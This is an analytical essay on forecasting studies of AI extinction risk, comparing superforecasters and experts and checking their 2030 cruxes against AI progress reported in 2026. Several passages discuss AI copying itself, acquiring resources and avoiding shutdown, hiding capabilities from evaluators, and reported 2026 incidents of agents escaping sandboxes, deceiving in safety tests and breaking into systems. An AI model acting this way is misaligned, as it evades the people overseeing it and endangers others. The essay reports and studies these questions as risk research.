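After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that cheap AI systems could fully replace human labor by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Under this supposition, their median was 1% for 2100 and 3% for 2200. The experts who answered had given 2% for 2100, and under the supposition gave 6% for 2100 and 7% for 2200. When participants supposed instead that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year, the medians for 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts.

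If the two groups had disagreed mainly about whether such AI would come in time, this supposition should have brought them together. The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' fell from nine to six under the first supposition and to three under the second, but the gap in percentage points grew in both cases. Expectations about timing thus explain some of the difference in ratios, but much of it remains. The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Someone who held both of their median views, 0.225% overall and 1% if AI can replace human labor by 2070, could give that AI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by then. Yet the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, which another question defined by a list of capabilities, was 2060. Medians from many people don't have to be consistent, and the superforecasters may also have thought that replacing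 human labor altogether would take much more than the listed capabilities.

### Objections to the tournament

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted that participants in the tournament had properly considered the arguments for AI risk. In a passage that Rosenberg and colleagues quote, he suggested that many participants had hardly encountered these arguments before, and that even a smart person couldn't absorb them in two months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

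Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the institute had apparently picked its experts for having some respectable publication on one of the risks. McCluskey also admitted to being a poor advocate for the worried side. After a long time on LessWrong, a forum where many people take AI risk seriously, McCluskey had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress was hype, and wasn't prepared to argue with them. Damien Laird wrote in a post-mortem that team members commented and messaged each other less as the tournament went on.

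The complaint about expertise is probably overstated, because the experts included researchers from leading AI laboratories. McCluskey may not have known who they were, since another participant remembers teammates as mostly anonymous usernames. But about 30 of the 169 people were AI experts, so a superforecaster could easily have met only a few of them, and perhaps none who could defend the case for extinction risk well.

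Other participants supported Laird's complaint in comments under the institute's announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the reasoning had faded. Another had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed anyone's mind, and had wanted to arrange calls. Even dozens of hours leave little time for AI when they are spread over several risks and dozens of questions.

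A commenter on the announcement says that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, and suggests that the experts who took part may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could cause extinction. Another commenter quotes the report's finding that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which AI risk is a leading concern. The experts' median of 3% therefore comes from a self-selected group and may not be typical of people who work on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so general forecasting skill isn't a reason to believe one group over the other.

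Forecasts this small may also be hard to interpret. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff said the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but expected a weaker effect among the participants, because superforecasters work with probabilities all the time and most experts had already formed a view. Nobody has checked this, and even a much weaker effect could change a forecast of 0.38% considerably. It would explain the gap between the groups only if it affected one of them more than the other.

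### The 2023 collaboration

The institute designed its second study partly to test these objections. It dropped the other risks, cut the number of people from 169 to 22, and had them talk to each other on calls. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study in 2025.

The institute recruited the skeptic group from tournament participants who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. It chose nine superforecasters and two domain experts whose written reasoning had stood out and who had been good to work with. For the concerned group, it wanted people likely to give existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research organisations such as Rethink Priorities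 and Epoch. This answered McCluskey's objection about as directly as a small study could, because people who worry about AI risk had recommended the advocates for their own side.

The work lasted eight weeks, from 1 April to 31 May. The institute asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median member of the concerned group worked 31. Skeptics had more to do because the institute asked them to prepare by reading material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. This included *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could transform the world within decades. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

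Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Each had to summarise the other's view before they looked for possible cruxes together. Institute staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long, and steered the discussion when it stalled. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative.

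The participants and the institute came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the institute turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, 33 in all, and asked everyone to spend about ten minutes on each. It then rewrote the most promising questions more carefully and chose four for longer forecasts, at about an hour per question.

### How far the two sides moved

Both groups forecast the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at the beginning and again at the end.

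| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 250 times the skeptics' to about 167 times, and the gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. Nearly all of that narrowing came from the concerned group, in which six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear direction.

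The medians don't show how close some members of the two groups were, or how widely the forecasts ranged. At the start, the most worried skeptic, at 3%, was closer to the least worried member of the concerned group, at 4%, than to most other skeptics. By the end, the highest skeptic forecast was 2% and the lowest concerned forecast was 2.4%. The lowest and highest forecasts in the study still differed by a factor of more than half a million.

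The reasons people gave suggest that the drop from 25% to 20% owed little to persuasion. Of the six who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had come out just before the study, and politicians had begun to take notice. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because they thought the change in public opinion made it more likely that countries would coordinate or slow down research. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about what regulation might achieve, which discussions in the study, the news or both could have prompted them to do.

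Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species went extinct after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from an existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Only the first clearly changed their mind about a fact relevant to the dispute. The study had no comparison group of worried people who followed the news that spring but didn't take part, so nobody can say how far the worried participants' forecasts would have fallen anyway.

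The institute also asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecasts were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned group. The skeptics' figure is about ten times their forecast of existential catastrophe, which fits their argument that some people would survive almost anything. The difficulty of killing the last few survivors therefore accounts for part of the ratio between the two groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe, but the groups were still 32-fold apart on this question, and the gap in percentage points was larger.

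### Limits of the 2023 collaboration

Participants understood each other well enough to summarise the other side's arguments, so Rosenberg and colleagues see the study as evidence that the disagreement wasn't simply due to a lack of engagement. Karger anticipates the objection that 50 to 100 hours was too little, and says there is no evidence that 1,000 would have produced agreement. That is fair, though no study has tried that many. The skeptics read the case for concern at length and questioned its defenders, while the concerned group had no comparable reading list from skeptics and spent less than half as long on the project. The study is therefore better evidence that skeptics keep their views after hearing the other side's arguments than that concerned people do.

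The institute wanted participants who disagreed but could explain their views and work with opponents. Such people may not be typical of either side. In a group of 11, choosing one or two different people could also have changed the median noticeably.

A harder problem is that the two camps differed in background as well as in their views on AI. All of the concerned participants were domain experts, while nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. Differences between the groups could therefore come from their opinions about AI, their professional training, their experience of being scored on short-range questions, or the people they associate with. The backgrounds overlapped somewhat, since two skeptics were domain experts and several concerned participants had strong public records on short-run forecasts. But with so few people, the study can't separate these explanations. A version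 that compared worried superforecasters with skeptical machine learning researchers would help to separate them.

Open Philanthropy's role is part of the same problem. It funded the project, and its staff suggested participants for the concerned group, recommended reading for the skeptics and supplied one of the visiting specialists. If this biased the study toward concern, it is more striking that the skeptics held to their views, because they were hearing the case for concern from people its supporters had chosen. But Open Philanthropy's involvement also means that many of the concerned participants came through a connected network, so what looks like a shared way of reasoning among people who worry about AI could partly be a habit of people in that network.

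The forecasts about cruxes are less reliable than the forecasts about catastrophe. Half of the conditional forecasts are calculated, and there is little evidence that people are good at predicting their own future opinions. One question, on whether AI systems would kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, appeared in both the ten-minute and the one-hour rounds. In the ten-minute round, this was among the events that would most alarm the concerned group. In the one-hour round, the group's median forecast of existential catastrophe if this happened was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. Individual answers in that round ranged from 6% to 90%.

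Concerned participants often said that particular policies passing by 2030 would hardly affect their estimates, yet within the eight weeks some of them lowered those estimates substantially because governments were paying more attention to AI. This doesn't strictly contradict what they said, since the questions concerned specific laws and the change was a general shift in mood. Still, if people can misjudge their reaction to events a few weeks away, their stated reactions to events in 2030 may be quite wrong too.

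## Near-term events as cruxes

If the two sides disagree about existential catastrophe because they expect different events by 2030, their forecasts should converge when both assume the same events have happened. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in the 2023 collaboration with 36 questions about events by 2030.

The table gives the medians for ten of the questions. For comparison, the concerned group started at a median of 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%.

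| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: skeptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: skeptics | Risk if it doesn't: concerned | Risk if it doesn't: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar body finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% | 22.8% | 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters become 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% | 25% | 0.19% |
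| AI heavily influences a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 20% | 1% | 20.9% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% | 0.25% | 17% | 1.3% | 23.4% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% | 18.9% | 0.12% |
| The computing power needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 32% | 0.30% | 23.1% | 0.10% |
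| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 30% | 0.21% | 20.7% | 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 65% | 70% | 25% | 0.12% | 16% | 0.12% |
| The US government requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.10% | 25% | 0.10% |

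Participants supplied about four-fifths of the possible forecasts, so the rows cover slightly different groups of people, and the medians within a row may not be consistent with each other.

The two groups' forecasts would mostly remain far apart after these events. If METR reported dangerous abilities, the concerned group's median would be 25 times the skeptics' instead of 250 times, but the difference would still be 24 percentage points. After a war between major powers, the difference would be almost 40 points. Five events not in the table would bring the medians within ten points of each other, all by lowering the concerned group's forecast. For example, that group's median would fall to 9% after an enforced international pause in AI research, and to 2% after a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had studied it accepted. But the group gave each of these two events only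 a 5% chance, and none of the five more than 20%.

The skeptics and the concerned group also disagreed less about AI's abilities than their names suggest. The skeptics thought reliable AI coding was slightly more likely than the concerned group did, and they put the chance of AI solving one of several famous open problems in mathematics at 20%, compared with the concerned group's 10%. The two groups differed much more over whether AI would behave dangerously and what governments would do.

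### Why the METR question was the best convergent crux

The METR question resolves as "yes" only if evaluators show the abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate them. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two versions of this question were together the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of opponents. The runner-up, a question about AI that writes and deploys AI on its own, was best for seven pairs.

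The question did well because the two sides predicted different answers and most people on both sides would treat the finding as bad news. The expected narrowing depends on a compromise between the two people's probabilities, which is about 5.5% when one person is at 25% and the other at 1%. By this estimate, the bad news is much less likely than the concerned person thinks, so that person should, on average, end up less worried and closer to the skeptic.

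By the same arithmetic, the two groups' views should move further apart when only the concerned group expects some good news. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group gave a median 65% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies suggested by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, while the skeptics gave 15%. Concerned participants would worry less if that many passed. At the compromise probability, that many probably won't pass, so the concerned group should on average become more worried, and the gap between the median pair should widen by 7%.

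Most of the narrowing from the METR question therefore comes from the concerned group becoming less worried if evaluators find nothing. Their median would fall from 25% to 22.8%, because AI would have advanced for years without showing abilities that they consider plausible. The skeptics' median would rise tenfold if evaluators did find the abilities, but the skeptics gave this only a 1% chance, so it adds little to the average narrowing.

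The size of the skeptics' reaction is also uncertain. Rosenberg and colleagues give the skeptics' median forecast after a positive finding as 1% in the main results but 0.25% in an appendix. Two skeptics would have raised their forecasts to 5%, one from 0.5% and the other, under the alias Kim, from 0.02%. Kim feared that a single mistake or one angry person could release a self-copying AI that nobody could track down. Another skeptic, James, doubted that the finding would mean much, because a model might barely pass, might never act the same way outside a test, and might have no tendency to harm anyone. James also expected people to respond by strengthening safeguards.

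Concerned participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 points, mainly because they would expect dangerous AI sooner. Two would have lowered theirs substantially. One, Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a capable and hostile AI would hide such abilities, so an AI that displayed them was probably aligned. Ume gave the finding only a 6% chance, which implies that Ume's forecast would have risen to almost 64% if evaluators found nothing, a result that would have made most of the concerned group less worried.

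The question's wording can be read in more than one way. Some skeptics with relatively high forecasts thought that models could meet the criteria in an unimpressive way, or that safety organisations had an incentive to announce that models had met them. Blake, the skeptic in the earlier worked example, would have gone "far, far lower" than 15% if the question had required a model to do these things unprompted in the real world. One concerned participant thought "yes" was unlikely because copies running on rented servers would leave traces, and an AI might have to break into other computers to survive. Part of the difference between 25% and 1% may therefore come from how people imagined the test.

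### Questions that would change nothing

Six questions had no value of information for the median person on either side:

- whether US growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030;
- whether AI would write, without human help, five review articles in well-regarded journals and five apps that reached Apple's top ten;
- whether supporters of one US party would be at least twice as likely as supporters of the other to call AI a top priority;
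- whether the US government would require AI systems to pass through testing before deployment;
- whether researchers would publish at least four demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models;
- whether experts in other fields, such as evolutionary biology, would endorse the instrumental convergence thesis.

More than half of each group thought the question about economic growth was irrelevant to the risk. This is surprising because people who debate AI often treat faster growth as a sign that transformative AI is near. Many participants saw no clear connection, and many didn't think 4% growth was unusual, since US growth had exceeded it every year from 1997 to 2000. One participant noted that large economic gains could mean either that AI was well enough aligned to be useful or that it was becoming more powerful. These answers show that modest growth is a poor crux, but they are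 little evidence about growth far outside past experience.

The groups' median expectations differed most on mandatory testing, 80% against 10%. Yet the median person in each group would have kept the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe whatever the government did. This suggests that disagreements about the near future don't explain the disagreement about catastrophe, since this question should otherwise have been among the most useful.

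Of the study's 37 questions, 17 had no value for the median skeptic, including those on milestones such as coding, robotics, famous mathematical problems and AI that forecasts better than superforecasters. These skeptics expected AI to improve, but doubted that such improvements were much evidence of whether it would kill everyone.

For skeptics, progress in lethal technology was the second most informative near-term question in absolute terms, behind only one about whether superforecasters would change their minds. This fits one of their main arguments, that killing every human is very hard even for a capable AI. The question was uninformative for the median concerned participant, whose estimate would have stayed at 25% either way. War between major powers was among the most informative questions for the concerned group and would raise their median estimate to 40%, but participants spent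 only about ten minutes on the question and left little explanation for the increase.

### Events that would alarm the skeptics

Skeptics' median forecast would rise to 1% if AI deliberately swayed an election, and to 1.3% after two escalating AI disasters. Either event would contradict their belief that people will keep AI under control. The disasters would also undermine their expectation that society will respond effectively to early harm. But the median skeptic gave each event less than a one-in-300 chance.

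Rosenberg and colleagues describe the disasters as events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people, but their full criteria also include economic damage. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years, must kill at least 100,000 people or cause $10 billion of damage. Two expensive failures in which nobody died could therefore count. Participants who pictured mass deaths had good reason to give very different conditional forecasts from those who pictured economic damage.

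Some developments would slightly reassure skeptics. Their median risk estimate would fall to 0.05% if worldwide corporate investment in AI dropped to a quarter of its 2021 level, and to 0.09% after a six-month international pause. Many of them expected AI to become very powerful eventually, but not soon enough to threaten humanity by 2100, so a slowdown would make them more confident that it won't do so by then.

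### Asking the same question twice

The repeated questions show how stable these forecasts were. The concerned group's median chance of a positive finding was 40% in the ten-minute version of the METR question and 25% in the one-hour version, while the skeptics' median was 1% in both. Yet the expected narrowing for the median pair barely changed, going from 5.7% to 5.35%. The question's value as a crux therefore looks more reliable than the individual numbers behind it.

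Answers to the question about escalating disasters were less stable. In the ten-minute version, the disasters would have raised the concerned group's median to 37%, whereas in the one-hour version they would have lowered it. The skeptics' median if the disasters occurred rose from 0.32% in the ten-minute version to 1.3% in the one-hour version. Based on the ten-minute answers, learning whether the disasters happened should narrow the gap between the median pair by about 1%, but based on the one-hour answers, it should widen the gap by about the same amount.

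A one-hour question asked whether the United States would adopt at least five of Muehlhauser's twelve policies by the end of 2030. The earlier version had required only four by 2030, so apart from a possible extra year, the new condition was harder to meet. Yet the skeptics' median rose from 15% to 50%, while the concerned group's fell from 65% to 36%, and the expected widening of 7% disappeared. People may have learned something between the two rounds, but this reversal suggests that some ten-minute answers were little more than first impressions.

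Chance also affects the rankings because each group had only 11 members. Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the same participants, so some people could appear more than once and others not at all. The concerned group's most informative questions mostly stayed near the top, but the order of the skeptics' lower-ranked questions was mostly due to chance.

### A wider search for informative questions

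The questions may have explained little because they were the wrong ones. McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then described a series of events, typically by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would be increasingly strong signs of danger. A team of writers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions. Interviewees could earn $1,000 if a question from their interview was among the most valuable.

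Eight superforecasters from the 2023 collaboration spent about a minute rating each question. The researchers used these ratings to help choose a smaller set, on which the superforecasters spent around 20 minutes per question. The superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The interview questions about events by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later events, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = .10).

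Careful interviews therefore seem to produce better questions, but the comparison favored them. People on forecasting platforms often choose questions because they find them interesting, while most of the interview questions had already been filtered for informativeness. Even so, the average near-term question scored only 1.2% of the maximum value of information.

The highest-rated near-term question was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or jobs. It averaged 3.55% of the maximum, mostly because of one superforecaster whose answers put it at 25%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without this forecaster, the average would be about 0.5%.

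McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, each of whom rated only some of the questions. Experts and superforecasters chose the same top question for 2030, but otherwise tended to rate different questions highly. The experts' highest-rated question overall was whether the world would still lack an aligned, human-level AI in 2070. It scored 14.7% of the maximum for them and 0.4% for the superforecasters, some of whom may have taken "no aligned AI" to mean that there was no such AI at all. The superforecasters' highest-rated question was whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it and the world would fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.3%, again largely because of one person.

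This difference resembles the one in 2023, when the concerned group cared most about alignment and skeptics wanted to see dangerous technology or behavior. But the evidence is weak. Only four to six experts rated each question, except the one about a million deaths, which none of them rated, and no difference between individual questions was statistically significant.

Questions about later events were much more informative for the experts. Those for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those about 2030 (p = .043). Superforecasters showed little difference, at 1.5% and 1.2%. At least for the experts, near-term cruxes may be weak less because of how people write the questions than because what happens by 2030 can reveal little about 2100.

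### How much of the gap near-term events explain

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that any specific near-term crux could explain about 5 to 10% of the disagreement, but this range mixes two measurements. For the median pair, the METR question would close between 5 and 6% of the gap, and no other near-term question would close as much as 3%. The higher end of the range comes from value of information, which measures how much a question would reduce a person's own uncertainty. For each person's most informative question, the median reduction would be 5.3% in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. The best estimate for the strongest single question is therefore about 5% of the gap. Most questions would close far less, and 14 of the 36 would leave the median pair further apart.

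Better questions may still exist. For 72 of the 121 pairs, a question other than METR's was the best convergent crux, so matching questions to pairs would improve somewhat on 5%. More precise wording might also help, because people imagined the METR test so differently. But the institute's researchers and participants considered about 250 ideas in 2023, and the separate interviews produced another 75 questions. If one near-term event explained most of the disagreement, these searches would have had a good chance of finding it.

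The 2023 collaboration didn't cover combinations of events, which is a more serious gap in the evidence. Adding up the narrowing for every near-term question that should bring the median pair closer, with repeated questions counted once, gives a rough total of 21%. This could be too high or too low, depending on how the events interact.

Some evidence suggests that combinations of events could make skeptics much more worried. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about four events together: AI shutting people out of ordinary life, extinction-level pathogens becoming feasible, a million deaths from AI, and developers shutting down an expensive AI that had sought power. The group's average estimate of extinction risk was 0.94% by then, partly because two members had raised theirs about fourfold since the earlier survey. It would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%, if all four events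 happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did. But the deadline for two of the events was 2050, and the researchers didn't ask the concerned experts about the same combinations. Those experts might also become more worried, in which case the two sides would still disagree.

The skeptics' very low starting forecasts also limit how much narrowing anyone could expect, but their conditional forecasts were well below what that limit allows. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and the chance of the METR finding at 1% could consistently forecast a risk of up to 10% if the finding occurred, but the skeptics' median was 1%. For the escalating disasters, the corresponding limit is 40%, and their median was 1.3%. Most skeptics still thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely even when they supposed that events they considered nearly impossible had happened, so their expectations for 2030 can't be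 the main reason their estimates are so low.

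## Whether estimates of risk moved when AI outran the forecasts

In 2023, participants could only predict how later events would change their minds. Some of those events have now happened, and AI has advanced faster than most people on either side expected. If the two sides disagreed about catastrophe mainly because they expected different things from AI in the near term, people whose expectations proved wrong should have changed their estimates of the risk. There is good evidence about which forecasts failed, but very little about how those forecasters now rate the risk.

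### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
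|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. It is hard to say how strongly this favors the experts as forecasters of AI, because that depends on how independent the four results were. If they were fully independent, the probabilities can be multiplied, and the experts gave this record about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, and if they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only between two and three. Neither figure gives the odds that the experts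 are right about extinction, since an AI that wins a gold medal early could still be easy to control.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. In both fields the experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. However, the AI specialists and the climate specialists were mostly different people, so this may only mean that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

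These errors help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. According to the institute, this was partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The test therefore gave an advantage to people who expect little change, and AI was the main area where that expectation was wrong.

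### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The institute also sorted participants into four groups by forecasting accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Nobody can therefore cite this record to argue that better forecasters favor a high or a low estimate. The result also counts against the idea that either worried people or skeptics are simply poor forecasters.

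It is much weaker evidence that no relationship exists. A score on 38 questions is partly luck, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If luck accounted for half of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2. With only about 30 AI specialists, a correlation within that group would also need to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

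Most of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and someone good at predicting the price of hydrogen may have no special insight into language models. The more worried group did give higher probabilities to the four AI results. But four results with a common cause can't establish that worried people forecast AI better in general, and even a reliable link between worry and accuracy over three years might not hold for forecasts to 2100.

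More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk.

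### Later forecasts had the same fault

People who made forecasts after 2022 could already see how quickly language models were improving, but still underestimated them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly.

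Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem that year.

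Working close to the technology did little to keep forecasters from underestimating its progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A model released soon afterwards reached about 12 hours on this measure, up from about five. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

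Todd's comparison is informal. Todd chose which forecasts to include and had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the ranking of the groups is less reliable than the tournament's scores. The general direction of the errors is hard to doubt, though, because so many separate forecasts shared it.

The economy is an exception, because most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. A skeptic who assumes the world changes slowly can accept these test scores and still find support for that assumption in the economic figures.

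### Where the 2030 questions stand

Several of the 2023 collaboration's questions about events by 2030 now look close to being settled, but whether one has been settled depends on its exact wording. The Forecasting Research Institute has been strict about wording elsewhere. In 2026 it asked a panel of experts whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

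The question on **novel mathematics** is the closest to a "yes". It was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but formal validation could take several years. Under Rosenberg and colleagues' wording, a "yes" also requires a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy to agree that people found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI, so the question remains open.

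A "yes" would surprise both sides, and the concerned group more, since they had given it a 10% chance and the skeptics 20%. It therefore wouldn't show that the concerned group had been right and the skeptics too complacent. The median skeptic had also said that the answer would not change their estimate of the risk at all, and for the concerned group the question was less than a quarter as informative as the one about METR's tests. By their own account, then, neither side would have much reason to revise its estimate because of such a solution.

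On **coding**, the question was whether, before 2030, an AI could "reliably" write bug-free programs longer than 10,000 lines, with detailed criteria taken from the forecasting platform Metaculus. METR's November 2026 report makes a "yes" look more likely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found rapid improvement in the skills that AI research requires. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete doubled about every four months in METR's original results, and that the update found some abilities still growing exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the results and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions,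 although the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

But METR's headline task lengths are for tasks that a model completes only half the time. That isn't reliable, and work that passes METR's checks can still have bugs, so the report alone doesn't settle the question. Even a "yes" wouldn't distinguish between the two sides, since both had thought it more likely than not.

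Progress has been slower on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People who expect AI to need human help for a long time can cite these results, though others can cite the doubling time as evidence that AI will surpass people soon.

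Another question was whether an AI would, without being asked, write AI software that was better at writing AI software, and deploy it without permission. AI now does much of the first part, but at its developers' request, so this doesn't meet the question's wording. In 2026, METR measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so the evidence is hard for outsiders to judge.

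Mowshowitz adds that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. This may or may not have changed how dangerous they think it is.

### The evaluators' question and the incidents of 2026

The METR question, the strongest crux of the 2023 collaboration, resolves "yes" only if evaluators find that leading models, under realistic conditions, can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

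AI agents did several alarming things in 2026 that are relevant to estimates of risk. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports three major incidents by early September in which agents got out of the closed environments their developers had put them in. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) reports that a British safety evaluation found agents running on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online. Anthropic also disclosed four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

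None of this amounts to the three findings together. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates breaking into a system and breaking out of one, which have both happened, from full escape, which remains hypothetical though perhaps not far off. The METR question is closest to full escape. The agents also left plenty of traces. David Rein of METR notes that current systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from reviewers, and *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) points to evidence left in logs and in the models' written reasoning. An AI that can't hide would probably struggle to avoid shutdown for long.

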